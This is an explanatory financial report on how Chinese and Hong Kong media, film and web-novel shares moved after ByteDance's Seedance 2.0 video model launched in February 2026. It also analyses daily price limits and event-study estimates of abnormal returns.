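# The Chinese stock market's reaction to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in February 2026

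## Seedance 2.0, the companies whose shares moved, and China's trading rules

Seedance 2.0 is an AI model that generates video. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, developed the model and opened it to a limited group of users in China on the weekend of 7 February 2026. On Monday 9 February, shares in Chinese publishing, film, games and AI companies jumped. Shah (2026) reported in *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.0, sparking major rally in AI stocks* that COL Group, an online publisher, rose 20%, the most its exchange allows in a day. Shanghai Film and the games company Perfect World each rose 10%, while the CSI 300, an index of 300 large mainland companies, gained 1.4%. None of these three companies owned the model, and ByteDance is not listed on any stock exchange.

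### What the model does

Users of earlier video generators mostly typed a description of the video they wanted. With Seedance 2.0, they can combine written instructions with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips in one request, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). The resulting video lasts 4 to 15 seconds, has its own soundtrack and can cut between several shots.

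The extra inputs work as references. In one demonstration, ByteDance gives the model four images, one each for the storyboard, character, setting and props, and asks for a 15-second film. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* describes another use, in which a user records a camera movement and the model repeats it in a generated scene. The model can also extend an existing clip or swap a character in it, and it keeps faces, clothing and scenery much the same from shot to shot.

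For a producer this control is worth more than prettier pictures. A drama needs a particular character to do a particular thing in a particular room, and a gorgeous clip in which the heroine's coat changes colour is waste. With weak control, the producer generates the shot again and again until one version fits. On the day of the first jump, Wallstreetcn's *What does Seedance 2.0 mean for AI applications?* (2026) summarised a note in which Bank of China Securities called the old way "gacha-style attempts", after the capsule-toy machines that dispense a random prize. The bank's analysts put the usable share of the new model's output above 90%. (Notes like this one are broker research, and the firms that write them also earn money from trading and from the companies they cover.)

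ByteDance published more detailed figures in April in its technical paper on the model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026). Evaluators scored clips from one to five, and a score of three or more counted as usable. The results for video generated from text alone include Kling 3.0, a rival model from the video platform Kuaishou, released days before Seedance 2.0.

| Share of clips usable for | Seedance 1.5 | Kling 3.0 | Seedance 2.0 |
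|---|---|---|---|
| Visual aesthetics | 96.9% | 91.1% | 96.3% |
| Motion | 46.9% | 82.8% | 97.6% |
| Following the instruction | 54.3% | 58.9% | 85.0% |

By this measure, Seedance 2.0's clips looked no better than Seedance 1.5's. The older model already made attractive clips, but about half of them moved wrongly and nearly half showed something other than what the user had asked for. As a rough calculation, suppose a usable shot must pass on all three counts and the three kinds of failure are independent. Then a quarter of Seedance 1.5's clips would pass, against 44% for Kling 3.0 and 80% for Seedance 2.0, and the average number of attempts per usable shot would fall from about four with Seedance 1.5 to 1.25 with Seedance 2.0. But a clip that fails in one way is probably more likely to fail in others. Seedance 1.5 may therefore have needed only a little over two attempts, which would make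 the reduction smaller but still large. Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 already offered part of that reduction.

The *Seedance 2.0* paper reports that the model still makes lip-sync errors when several people speak, which is a weakness for drama. It also gives the model's native resolution as 480p or 720p, although TechNode (2026) and other outlets reported 2K in February. Video at 720p looks fine on a phone, but cinemas project at 2K or more, so the model as released suited phone video much better than feature films.

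Early users reported savings. In Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, a professional creator named Tang said that a one-minute video now took about half a day, down from three or four days. Another user made a two-minute science-fiction film for 330.6 yuan, about $45, according to Asia Society's *China 5*. These are single cases, and neither figure covers marketing, which producers still have to pay for.

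### The release and the Hollywood letters

Testing began on Saturday 7 February on Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese app for AI images and video. Sixth Tone, Asia Society and Shah all give that date, while Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance launch of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks*, gives Sunday. The difference does not matter for share prices, because the exchanges were closed from Friday afternoon until Monday morning.

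On that Monday, the first day of the rally, Pan Tianhong, who founded the technology channel MediaStorm, posted a video about the model that drew millions of views. Pan had uploaded a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model had produced speech almost identical to his real voice. Jimeng's operators announced the same day that users could no longer supply realistic photos or videos of people as references, TechNode reported. The Jimeng and Doubao apps also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital double. This first restriction hurt anyone who hoped to film with images of real actors but did not affect the use of cartoon characters.

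The formal launch followed on Thursday 12 February. American reports, such as Axios' *Scoop* (2026), tend to use that date, but measuring the share reaction from then misses the jump three days earlier. Access was still restricted after the formal launch. Users needed points or a paid membership, and AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) still described a limited test version in China on 16 February.

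By then clips of Hollywood stars and characters had spread worldwide. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, demanded on 12 February that ByteDance stop infringing its members' rights. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter on Friday 13 February. Its lawyers accused ByteDance of supplying the service with a "pirated library" of characters from Star Wars, Marvel and other franchises, Axios reported. Paramount Skydance sent a letter on Saturday 14 February, according to Outlook India's *ByteDance Pledges Curbs On Seedance 2.0 After Paramount And Disney's Legal Threat*. TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models* reported that Paramount's lawyers named South Park, Star Trek and The Godfather among other titles, and objected both to training the model on Paramount's works and to the videos it generated.

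ByteDance answered that it respected intellectual property and would "strengthen current safeguards". Most accounts, including TheWrap's *ByteDance to Implement AI Safeguards After Seedance 2.0 Pushback From Disney, Paramount*, date this promise to Monday 16 February, but AFP received the statement on Sunday and published it on Monday. The Motion Picture Association sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI firm, as Axios reported in *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In March ByteDance suspended the global release over the dispute, according to Caixin (2026). Later that month it prepared an international version inside its editing app CapCut, with real faces blocked, according to The Next Web (2026).

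Chinese exchanges close at 3 p.m., which is 2 a.m. in New York, and Friday 13 February was their last session before a long holiday. Disney's letter therefore almost certainly came too late for mainland investors to trade on before the break, and Paramount's certainly did. That week's share prices were set before the copyright dispute had led to legal letters.

### The companies investors bought

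ByteDance collects the fees for Seedance, but its shares are not listed. If they were, most of the money would presumably have gone there. Investors who wanted exposure had to look for companies that might use the model, supply it with material or benefit from the attention. *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector* (Cheng, 2026) mentioned gains for "ByteDance-related" companies as well as for makers of AI content. Kuaishou was the closest listed alternative to a stake in a video model, but a better Seedance is bad for its competing model, Kling. Kling brought in more than $20 million in December 2025, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026).

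Shares in companies that own web novels were the most obvious ones to buy. These companies hold intellectual property (IP), the rights to novels, characters and films that others can adapt. A platform with a vast catalogue of serial fiction can afford to film very little of it, so when filming becomes cheaper, more of the catalogue is worth adapting. This group includes COL Group, iReader and China Literature, which trades in Hong Kong and rose more than 9% on the first morning, according to Stock News' *CHINA LIT Shares Surge Over 9% as ByteDance's AI Video Model Impresses*. Tang, the creator who had saved so much time, also expected rights to become more valuable. She told Sixth Tone that once anyone can operate the tool, creators "will need stronger IP and distinctive identities".

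Other companies make short dramas, which are series with episodes of one to a few minutes that people watch mainly on their phones. AI video lowers a cost these companies already have. COL also makes short dramas, but its shares are a stake in several businesses. COL Group's *概要* (2026), the summary of its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, describes its main activities as web literature in China and short dramas abroad. It puts COL's share of the Chinese web-literature market at 1.6%, third among platforms that depend on copyrights. According to COL Group's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, COL had also made several hundred AI comic dramas and earned more than 40% of its revenue overseas.

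The case for film studios and cinemas is weaker. A studio may save on effects and test footage, but a cinema chain depends on ticket sales, which cheap clips for phones don't increase and might even reduce by keeping people at home. Yet cinema chains such as Wanda Film and Hengdian joined the rally on 10 February. 財華香港網 (Finet), a Hong Kong financial news site, also attributed their rise to advance sales for the Spring Festival film season, which had opened on 9 February and passed 100 million yuan the next afternoon.

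Publishers and data suppliers have footage, pictures and text that developers need to train video models. If courts or regulators make developers pay for this material, owners of large licensed collections will be able to sell it. Disney had shown that such deals were possible in 2025, when it agreed to license characters to OpenAI's video platform Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, as Axios noted. Games companies have a looser connection, because games are interactive and a video generator can supply only their trailers and filmed scenes. Still, ByteDance's researchers list game animation among the model's uses, and Feng Ji, who runs the studio behind the hit game Black Myth: Wukong, praised the model publicly.

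The table lists some of the main companies, and its last column shows how far each share's price is allowed to move in a day. A-shares are mainland companies' shares that trade in yuan in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing.

| Company | Main business | Where it trades | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COL Group | Web novels, short dramas | Shenzhen, ChiNext | 20% |
| iReader | Web novels | Shanghai, main board | 10% |
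| China Literature | Web novels | Hong Kong | None |
| Enlight Media | Films | Shenzhen, ChiNext | 20% |
| Shanghai Film | Films and cinemas | Shanghai, main board | 10% |
| Wanda Film | Cinemas and films | Shenzhen, main board | 10% |
| Perfect World | Games | Shenzhen, main board | 10% |
| Kuaishou | Video platform, owner of Kling | Hong Kong | None |

### The market for AI comic dramas before the launch

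Much of the excitement was about AI comic dramas (AI *manju* in Chinese), which are short dramas in comic or animated style made largely with AI tools. The tools draw the pictures, plan the shots and add the voices, often from the text of a web novel. Just before the launch, Zhang Juanjuan (张娟娟) collected the available figures in a Securities Times article, *AI漫剧市场大爆发 上市公司争相掘金*. The research firm DataEye put the Chinese comic-drama market at 16.8 billion yuan in 2025 and forecast more than 24 billion for 2026. Short dramas and comic dramas together came to 100 billion yuan. DataEye also estimated that comic dramas had 120 million users in 2025 and expected 280 million in 2026.

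The 16.8 billion yuan covers all comic dramas, only some of which were made with AI. AI comic dramas accounted for 28 of the 100 most-watched comic dramas in 2025 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. COL Group's *行業概覽*, the industry chapter of its draft prospectus, values digital entertainment in China at 609.6 billion yuan in 2024, so comic dramas amounted to less than 3% of it.

Before Seedance 2.0, AI production was already cheap and supply was growing rapidly. Zhang reported that an AI comic drama cost a fifth as much per minute as a conventional animated short drama, and that AI series with lifelike actors cost over 60% less than filmed ones. Douyin alone carried 37,583 new comic dramas in 2025, more than 30,000 of them in the second half. Cheap AI production was therefore no longer news to investors by 9 February, and the value of Seedance 2.0 depended on how much more it could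 save. If AI has already cut the cost of animation to a fifth, a tool that halves the remainder saves another tenth of the original cost. The savings may be larger for live-action styles, where more of the old cost remained and faulty motion had been harder to hide.

Zhang counted 16 companies with A-shares that had publicly announced AI comic-drama plans, and their shares had risen by more than 16% on average since the start of 2026. On 3 February, investors owed more than 8.8 billion yuan on loans used to buy these shares, up more than 14% since the end of December. Earnings did little to justify the gains. Inly Media, an advertising company whose shares had gained almost 60%, and the animation company Alpha Group had only just returned to profit in 2025. When profits are that close to zero, the price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by the past twelve months' earnings per share)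 can be very high and of little use to investors.

### Price limits, notices and the holiday

Chinese traders call the shares of companies on such a list concept stocks. Investors trade them as a group because of one theme, whether or not that theme brings each company much income. A company can be included with only a weak link to the theme. Inly, for example, told investors that it made AI comic dramas with Veo 3 and Nano Banana, both Google models. A rise in its shares after a ByteDance launch would therefore reflect interest in the theme much more than Inly's use of Seedance.

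The exchanges set a daily price limit on how far a share may rise or fall from the previous day's close. The limit is 10% for most companies on the main boards and 20% on ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for younger firms. A share at the top of its range is limit-up, and one at the bottom is limit-down. Trading can continue at the upper limit, but no one may bid higher, so some buy orders go unfilled when buyers want more shares than holders will sell. Investors also cannot sell A-shares on the day they buy them.

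These rules may have capped the first-day gains of 20% for COL and 10% for Shanghai Film, so the figures don't show that investors liked COL twice as much. A second day of gains may only complete a move that the limit interrupted, without any new cause. Two limit-ups in a row add up to 21% on the main boards and 44% on ChiNext. Hong Kong has no such limit. On 10 February, when a string of mainland film shares closed limit-up, the Hong Kong film and entertainment companies that Finet listed rose by between 3% and 6%. They are different companies with different investors, so the gap proves little by itself, but it is a reason to doubt that every mainland share that hit its limit would otherwise have risen much further.

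A company whose share price departs too far from the market must publish an abnormal-fluctuation notice. Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026) gives the threshold for ordinary main-board shares as 20% over three consecutive trading days; on ChiNext it is 30%. The exchange subtracts the index's movement from the share's movement each day and adds up the differences. If a main-board share rises by its 10% daily limit two days in a row, while the index gains 1% on the first day and nothing on the second, its total is 19%, just short of the threshold. A ChiNext share that rises by its 20% limit on both days reaches 39%, so the company has to publish a notice. A company that reaches the threshold must then check whether it or its controlling shareholders hold undisclosed news that could explain the price. Economists make a similar subtraction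 to calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's return that the general movement of the market does not explain.

In February the exchanges still limited daily price moves to 5% for shares with a risk warning, which are labelled ST. In the spring they proposed raising the limit to 10%, according to HKEX's *有關上海證券交易所及深圳證券交易所交易規則修訂的市場諮詢* (2026), and they did so on 6 July.

Mainland exchanges also closed from 14 to 23 February for the Spring Festival, leaving only five sessions between the model's first appearance and the break. The Shanghai Composite index gained 0.41% over those sessions, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *沪市市场运行情况例行发布* (2026). Investors who still held shares at Friday's close could not sell them until 24 February. The holiday films opened during the break, and Asia Society had noted beforehand that rival AI developers were expected to release new models then.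 The first prices on 24 February therefore reflected all of that news, as well as the letters from Hollywood.

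## Share prices from 9 to 25 February 2026

Shares in publishing, film and games companies rose together on Monday 9 and Tuesday 10 February. On Wednesday some were falling, while others again rose by the daily limit. When the mainland exchanges reopened on 24 February after the Lunar New Year holiday, media shares fell more than those of any other sector.

The table shows the changes for the main companies, at the close unless otherwise noted. A dash means the market reports and company notices from those days give no figure.

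| Company | Business | Exchange | 9 Feb | 10 Feb | 11–13 Feb | 24–25 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COL Group | Web novels, short dramas | Shenzhen, ChiNext | +20% | +20% | – | – |
| iReader | Web novels | Shanghai | +10% | +10% | +10% on 11 and 12 Feb, roughly +9% or more on 13 Feb | – |
| Decai | Building decoration | Shanghai | +10% | +10% | +10% on 11 and 12 Feb | 20% behind the index over 13, 24 and 25 Feb |
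| Perfect World | Games | Shenzhen | +10% | – | – | – |
| Huace Media | Television dramas | Shenzhen, ChiNext | About +7% (possibly intraday) | – | – | – |
| Shanghai Film | Films and cinemas | Shanghai | +10% | +10% | – | −10% on 24 Feb |
| Enlight Media | Films | Shenzhen, ChiNext | – | +20% | – | −20% on 24 Feb |
| Jiecheng | Film and television rights | Shenzhen, ChiNext | – | +20% | – | – |
| China Film | Films and cinemas | Shanghai | – | +10% | – | −10% on 24 Feb |
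| Hengdian Film | Cinemas and films | Shanghai | – | +10% | – | −10% on 24 Feb, near −10% on 25 Feb |
| Huanrui Century | Television dramas | Shenzhen | – | +10% | Sharp fall on 12 Feb | Over 20% behind the index over 12, 13 and 24 Feb |
| Wanda Film | Cinemas and films | Shenzhen | – | +10% | – | – |
| Alpha Group | Animation | Shenzhen | – | +10% | – | – |
| Bona Film | Films | Shenzhen | – | – | Sharp fall on 12 Feb | −10% on 24 Feb |
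| Visual China | Picture library | Shenzhen | – | – | – | −10% on 24 Feb |
| China Literature | Web novels | Hong Kong | Over +9% (intraday) | – | +6.1% on 13 Feb (intraday) | – |

English-language reports from these days sometimes get the companies' names wrong. *China Stocks Gain as Media Shares Rally* (Samonte, 2026) lists "Beijing Jebsen Technology" as rising 20% on 10 February. This is Jiecheng, whose English name is Beijing Jetsen Technology, and Finet's Chinese-language list shows the same rise under the correct stock code. *CHINA LIT Defies Market Downturn with Near 8% Surge* (Stock News, 2026) calls COL Group "Chinese All". Machine-translated reports also include C3.ai, an American software company, among the Chinese shares that rose by the daily limit. The company is probably iReader, whose own notices and Chinese press coverage show that its shares rose by the limit on those days.

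### Monday and Tuesday

Media shares fell 3.30% between 2 and 6 February, the week before the launch, almost three times as much as the CSI 300, according to *可灵 AI3.0 发布，春节档有望持续催化 AI 应用及游戏 IP 潮玩*, a weekly note from the Chinese brokerage Guosen Securities (2026). The STAR 50, an index of 50 large companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell 5.76% that week, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Some of Monday's rise may therefore have been a rebound.

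Hengdian Film was an exception. Its shares gained 83.98% in the ten sessions to the close on 9 February, according to the company's notice of that day, while the Shanghai Composite slipped 0.23%. Most of that gain came before Seedance 2.0 launched. The shares rose by the daily limit four sessions in a row from 29 January to 3 February, according to the company's notice of early February, before anyone outside ByteDance's test group could have used the model.

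The Shanghai Composite moved much less than these shares throughout the period. The table below combines the Shanghai Stock Exchange's weekly figures with press reports of daily closes. The levels for 9 and 24 February are calculated from the percentage changes.

| Date | Shanghai Composite | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 6 February | 4,066 | −1.27% on the week |
| Monday 9 February | About 4,123 | About +1.4% on the day |
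| Tuesday 10 February | 4,128 | +0.13% on the day |
| Friday 13 February | 4,082 | −1.1% since Tuesday |
| Tuesday 24 February | About 4,118 | +0.87% on the day |
| Friday 27 February | 4,163 | +1.98% on the week |

A share that rose 10% on Monday beat the CSI 300 by 8.6 percentage points. Huace's smaller gain of about 7% is in one way more informative than the gains at the limit, because Huace trades on ChiNext and its shares could have risen by 20%.

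Tuesday is a cleaner test because the market hardly moved, with the Shanghai Composite up 0.13% and the Shenzhen Component, the main index of the Shenzhen exchange, up 0.02%. Samonte reported that COL Group, Enlight and Jiecheng all closed 20% higher. Caixin reported that COL and iReader were still rising around midday. COL gained 44% over the two days.

By then the buying had spread through the film business. Finet listed seven main-board companies that closed limit-up: Huanrui Century, China Film, the cinema chain Jinyi, Alpha Group, Wanda Film, Shanghai Film and Hengdian. The holiday film season also favoured the cinema operators among them.

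### The split on Wednesday and Thursday

After surging for two days, the group was mixed on Wednesday 11 February. iReader and Decai closed limit-up for the third day running, but cinema shares, suppliers of training data and many short-drama companies began to fall. Some of these fell by the limit over Wednesday and Thursday.

In *AI漫剧概念受市场追捧 多只个股提示风险* (2026), the Securities Times reporter Ye Lingzhen (叶玲珍) dates the split in AI comic-drama shares a day later, to Thursday 12 February. Ye reports that Bona Film and Huanrui Century fell sharply that day, while iReader and Decai each recorded a fourth limit-up in a row. Huanrui had been limit-up two days earlier. The two dates could both be right if only some shares fell on Wednesday and the falls were heavier on Thursday. Either way, the shares had stopped rising together before the end of the week.

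Company notices confirm the run of limit-ups. On 11 February, iReader reported that its shares had beaten the index by more than 20% over three days. After two limit-ups, they were about 18.5% ahead of the index, just short of the threshold for a notice, and the third took them well past it.

Decai's shares rose 46.40% from 9 to 12 February, according to the company's risk notice of 13 February. Four consecutive rises of 10%, the daily limit, compound to 46.41%, so, allowing for rounding, the shares must have closed at the limit on all four days.

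Decai's notice also shows that the turnover rate, the share of a company's tradable stock that changes hands in a day, rose from 0.89% to 20.75% over those four sessions. When a price reaches the limit on very low turnover, it is usually because hardly anyone is willing to sell. When a fifth of the stock changes hands in a day, many holders are selling, and the price stays at the limit only because new buyers keep taking their shares. Investors who bought on Thursday paid 33% more than Monday's closing price.

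This may be because some buyers were following the shares that were still rising. The business that Decai might gain from AI video does not explain it, since Decai decorates buildings and its link to comic dramas was a two-month-old subsidiary without orders or revenue. iReader at least owns novels that a producer could adapt. If investors had spent Wednesday working out which companies Seedance 2.0 would help, iReader might well have stayed among the winners, but it is hard to see how Decai could have.

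The approaching holiday may have added to the selling elsewhere. Samonte noted on Tuesday that trading was already thinning ahead of the break. Zhang Xia, a strategist at China Merchants Securities, later said that some investors had left the market before the holiday to avoid risk. Investors who had gained 20% or 40% in two days had more reason than most to sell.

### Friday, and the shares in Hong Kong

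Most of the market had fallen back by Friday 13 February, but iReader kept rising. According to its notice that day, which used a new count starting on Thursday, iReader outperformed the index by more than 20% over two sessions. Two daily rises at the 10% limit add up to about 20%, so the lead could exceed 20% only if the index fell. The Composite had lost 1.1% since Tuesday, so iReader must have risen by roughly 9% or more on Friday.

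iReader's shares rose about 60% in the five sessions after the launch. The figure in the notice is lower, at 52.31%, because it covers ten sessions, including the week before the launch, when the shares fell about 5%.

China Literature, the other large owner of web novels, also rose on Friday, while the wider market was falling. Its Hong Kong shares gained almost 8% at one point and were up 6.11%, at HK$40.68, when Stock News reported on them during trading. Stock News linked the rise to Seedance 2.0's popularity abroad and to a post by Elon Musk, who had shared material about the model with the comment "It's happening fast". Hong Kong has no daily price limit, so a limit on an earlier day could not have delayed the gain until Friday.

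Shares in Hong Kong's film companies had moved less. On Tuesday Damai Entertainment, which sells tickets and invests in films, closed up 6.12%, and Linmon Media, which makes television dramas, rose 5.42%. Strawbear Entertainment gained 3.75%, Shaw Brothers 3.17% and the ticketing platform Maoyan 2.93%, according to Finet.

Stock News' *MAOYAN ENT Shares Surge Over 4% in Late Trading* (2026), dated 13 February, reports that Maoyan's shares were up 3.76% at the time of writing. But it cites ticket sales from the afternoon of 10 February as news, so the share price may also be from that day.

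Kuaishou would be the most useful Hong Kong share for judging whether investors expected Seedance 2.0 to hurt ByteDance's competitors. Its price should have fallen, while companies that use video models rose, if investors thought Seedance 2.0 would take customers from Kling, but it could have risen too if they thought better models would enlarge the whole market. Caixin describes the launch as a new stage in ByteDance's rivalry with Kuaishou but gives share moves only for COL Group and iReader. Finet lists only film and entertainment companies, and none of the large platforms that stream full-length dramas, such as iQiyi and Tencent Video. The gains at COL and China Literature therefore don't show whether investors expected the model to hurt ByteDance's competitors.

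### After the holiday

Mainland trading resumed on Tuesday 24 February. The CSI 300 gained 1.01%, and 4,006 shares rose while 1,392 fell, as Wu Yuhua (吴玉华, 2026) reported in *A股三大指数马年首日上涨 机构称春季行情有望延续*. Media fell 3.20%, the largest loss among 31 sectors.

The film shares that had led on 10 February were among the biggest losers. Enlight fell 20%, the ChiNext limit. The film and cinema company Omnijoi lost more than 18%, and Bona, Hengdian, Shanghai Film and China Film all closed limit-down. Visual China, which licenses photographs, and People.cn, a news site, also closed limit-down. Only 21 shares in the mainland market closed limit-down that day, and at least seven of them were media shares.

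Holiday ticket sales could explain the falls at cinema chains, but hardly those at a picture library and a news site. Other AI shares also slipped, and the computer sector, which includes many software companies, lost 1.81%. But makers of optical modules, which carry data between the machines in AI data centres, were among the day's stronger groups. Investors were apparently selling shares in companies that might use AI, or supply it with material, more than shares in those that build its hardware.

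Some companies' shares had begun to fall earlier. According to Huanrui's notice of 24 February, its shares trailed the index by more than 20% over 12, 13 and 24 February. That shortfall was about twice their gain on 10 February. Disney's letter came after the 12 February session, so it cannot have started the fall.

Hengdian's shares reversed faster. According to the company's notice of 26 February, they lagged the index by more than 20% over 24 and 25 February alone. On the 24th they fell 10% while the Composite rose 0.87%, a gap of nearly 11 percentage points. To reach 20, they must have fallen by close to their limit again on the 25th, unless the index rose strongly that day.

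Decai also gave up much of its gain. Its shares trailed the index by 20% over 13, 24 and 25 February, according to its notice of 26 February. If the shares themselves lost about a fifth, a holding worth 100 yuan on 6 February, before the launch, rose to 146 yuan at its peak and then fell to about 117. An investor who bought at the close on Thursday 12 February would have lost about a fifth in three sessions, and could not have sold until Friday under mainland trading rules.

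Enlight rose 20% on 10 February and fell 20% on 24 February, which together make a 4% loss because the fall is calculated from a higher price. Shanghai Film's two limit-ups and one limit-down make a gain of about 9%. Both figures exclude the sessions from 11 to 13 February, when many film shares were already falling, so the actual results were probably worse.

Wu does not name COL Group or iReader among the media shares that fell on 24 February. The list is incomplete, so they may have fallen too, but Wu would probably have mentioned a 20% drop at COL, which had led the rally on its first day.

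## How much of the rise was due to Seedance 2.0

Economists use event studies to measure how news affects a share price. They estimate how far the share would have moved that day without the news, subtract this from its actual movement, and attribute the rest to the news. For COL Group on Monday 9 February, that leaves about 18.6 percentage points of the 20% rise. But the subtraction removes only the general movement of the market, so the remainder could also reflect the opening of advance ticket sales for the holiday films that day and a rise in AI comic-drama shares that had been under way for weeks.

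### How an event study works

MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual version:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's return on the day, and M is the market's return. β (beta) is how many percent the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier trading, for example the 120 trading days before the event. They leave out the event days because the jump would raise their estimate of a normal day's return. To cover several days, they add up the daily abnormal returns.

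When earlier prices are not available, MacKinlay allows a shortcut that sets α to zero and β to one, so that the share should simply match the market. Shah gives the two figures needed for COL's first day, a 20% rise for the share and 1.4% for the CSI 300:

20% − 1.4% = 18.6%

MacKinlay advises against the shortcut where a proper estimate is possible, since few shares move one for one with the market. Here it makes little difference. If COL normally moves twice as far as the market, the market accounts for 2.8 points of the first 20% gain, leaving 17.2. On Tuesday the Shanghai Composite gained only 0.13%, so nearly all of COL's second 20% gain was abnormal. Using the shortcut, the abnormal returns for the two days total about 38.5%.

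These numbers are very large for an event study. MacKinlay's example covers 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies, and good news raised their shares by an average of 0.97% more than normal on the day. COL's rise above normal on the first day, a Monday, was about 19 times that. Ordinary daily noise is not a plausible explanation, but it is hard to say what caused the rise.

An event study also assumes that rational investors put news into the price at once, so MacKinlay treats the abnormal return as the change in a company's value. If investors overreact, the method still measures the price change correctly, but not the change in value. This is a concern with concept stocks, which people often buy because others are buying.

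### Why price limits spoil the measurement

If a piece of news makes a company worth 46% more, its share price can rise by that amount at once in Hong Kong. On the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen, where daily rises are capped at 10%, it needs four days, because four rises of 10% compound to 46%. A researcher who measures only the first day finds a 10% rise, and one who measures two days finds 21%. Measuring all four days captures the full effect, but also includes the effects of anything else that moved the price that week.

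*Effectiveness of price limits* (Qi, 2023) tested this on ChiNext, the Shenzhen board where COL trades. The exchange widened ChiNext's daily limit from 10% to 20% on 24 August 2020, and the paper compared prices, trading volume and volatility before and after. It found that limits delay price adjustment, push volatility into later days and interfere with trading.

*Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) models this delay mathematically, with part of the price movement that the limit blocks carrying over to the next day. Even when the limit is very large, there is still a substantial probability of a second limit-up the next day. A fall to the lower limit that day becomes very unlikely, because it would take a separate shock large enough to also overcome the leftover demand. COL's second 20% rise could have come from demand left over from Monday.

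A price limit can stop a share from rising as far as it would in free trading, but it can also attract buyers, so a limit-up isn't necessarily the least the share would have risen without the limit. *Daily price limits and destructive market behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange to see who buys when a share reaches its upper limit. It treated institutions as one group and divided individuals into five groups by the size of their holdings, with the largest holding more than 10 million yuan of shares on average.

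*Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017), a plain-language summary of the work, reports that these large individual investors bought, on balance, 0.69% of a company's tradable shares on the day it closed limit-up and sold 0.51% the next day. Investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the first day and bought on the second. Prices usually rose again on the second morning, which gave the large investors their profit, but fell back in the longer run. The more the large investors had bought, the further prices later fell.

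Chen and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence that large investors don't simply buy any share that has risen a lot. First, prices did not keep rising the day after a gain just under 10% the way they did after a gain that hit the 10% limit. Second, they followed 119 companies that received the ST risk label between 2012 and 2015, which cut their daily limit from 10% to 5%. Investors could usually predict the label two or three months ahead, so it carried little news when it arrived. Yet large investors began buying at the 5% limit and selling the next day only after the tighter limit applied. Gains above 4% also became more common, although the limit was meant to calm the market.

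This is good evidence that the limit causes some of the buying, though it is based on older data and averages across many shares. Nobody has published account records for February 2026 that would show whether the same thing happened to COL or iReader. Some shares closed limit-up on Tuesday and were falling by Thursday, which fits the pattern but would also fit any other kind of overreaction.

A limit-up can therefore understate the effect of the news, because it blocks some buyers, or overstate it, because it attracts others. Shares that didn't hit a limit avoid most of this problem. Huace Media rose about 5.6% more than the market on Monday, and China Literature was up over 9% that morning in Hong Kong. These gains were smaller than COL's, but they are probably a better guide to what the news was worth to a typical owner of stories or dramas.

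ChiNext prices may also be somewhat more reliable than main-board prices. *涨跌停制度变革、股票流动性与资本市场表现*, a Chinese study of the 2020 reform, found that under the 20% limit a given amount of trading moved prices by nearly a fifth less, and that the wider limit restrained speculative manipulation. By that reasoning, COL's gain is harder to dismiss than the four consecutive limit-ups at Decai, the building decorator.

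### The market and the rally before the launch

The event study already subtracts the overall market's rise, but a rebound from earlier losses could also have contributed. Media shares had fallen 3.3% in the week before the launch, so a full recovery would take a gain of about 3.4%. Adding Monday's 1.4% market gain makes 4.8%, which is less than a quarter of COL's rise and less than half the maximum daily rise allowed for a main-board stock.

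The 16 AI comic-drama companies that the Securities Times counted before the launch had already gained more than 16% on average since the start of the year, or under 1% a day. A steady trend of that size would account for almost none of a 20% jump. But rallies are uneven, and some of these shares had already risen by the daily limit on several days.

Hengdian Film is the clearest case. According to the company's notice of 10 February, its shares rose 83.98% over the ten trading days from 27 January to 9 February. Only the last of those days came after the launch, and the shares could rise by no more than 10% on it. The gain before the launch was therefore at least:

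1.8398 ÷ 1.10 − 1 = 67%

A holding worth 100 yuan at the close on 26 January was worth at least 167 yuan on Friday 6 February, the day before testing of Seedance 2.0 began, and 184 yuan on Monday. At most 17 of the 84 yuan of profit, about a fifth, came on the first trading day after the launch. Crediting all of that to Seedance 2.0 assumes that the film season, the market and the earlier momentum added nothing that day.

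Hengdian's notice of 4 February records that its shares rose by the daily limit on four trading days in a row, ending on 3 February. Those rises compound to 46%, which is most of the early gain. The later notice shows that buying had also resumed before the weekend. Over 5, 6 and 9 February together, the shares beat the Shanghai index by more than 20 percentage points. Monday the 9th can account for at most about 8.6 of those points, so at least 11 came on the Thursday and Friday, before anyone outside ByteDance's test group could try the model.

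Hengdian's abnormal return also depends heavily on which period is treated as normal. Based on the nine sessions before the launch, its normal daily gain would be nearly 6%, so a limit-up on Monday would leave an abnormal return of only about 4%. Based on 120 days ending in mid-January, before the run began, the same limit-up would probably leave more than 8%. Neither choice is absurd, but the first assumes the rally would have continued anyway, while the second credits Seedance 2.0 with most of Monday's gain.

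Hengdian's result may not apply to the whole group, because its run was exceptional. iReader's shares, for example, had fallen in the week before the launch, so they had no upward trend to continue.

The earlier rally and the launch could also both have been necessary. Investors had borrowed heavily to buy comic-drama shares, and many were presumably watching for more good news. Seedance 2.0 may have caused Monday's jump, while the investors already following these shares determined its size. In that case, an event study would attribute the whole jump to the launch. This would be correct in the sense that the shares would not have jumped that Monday without the model, but it would not show that the model was worth that much to the companies.

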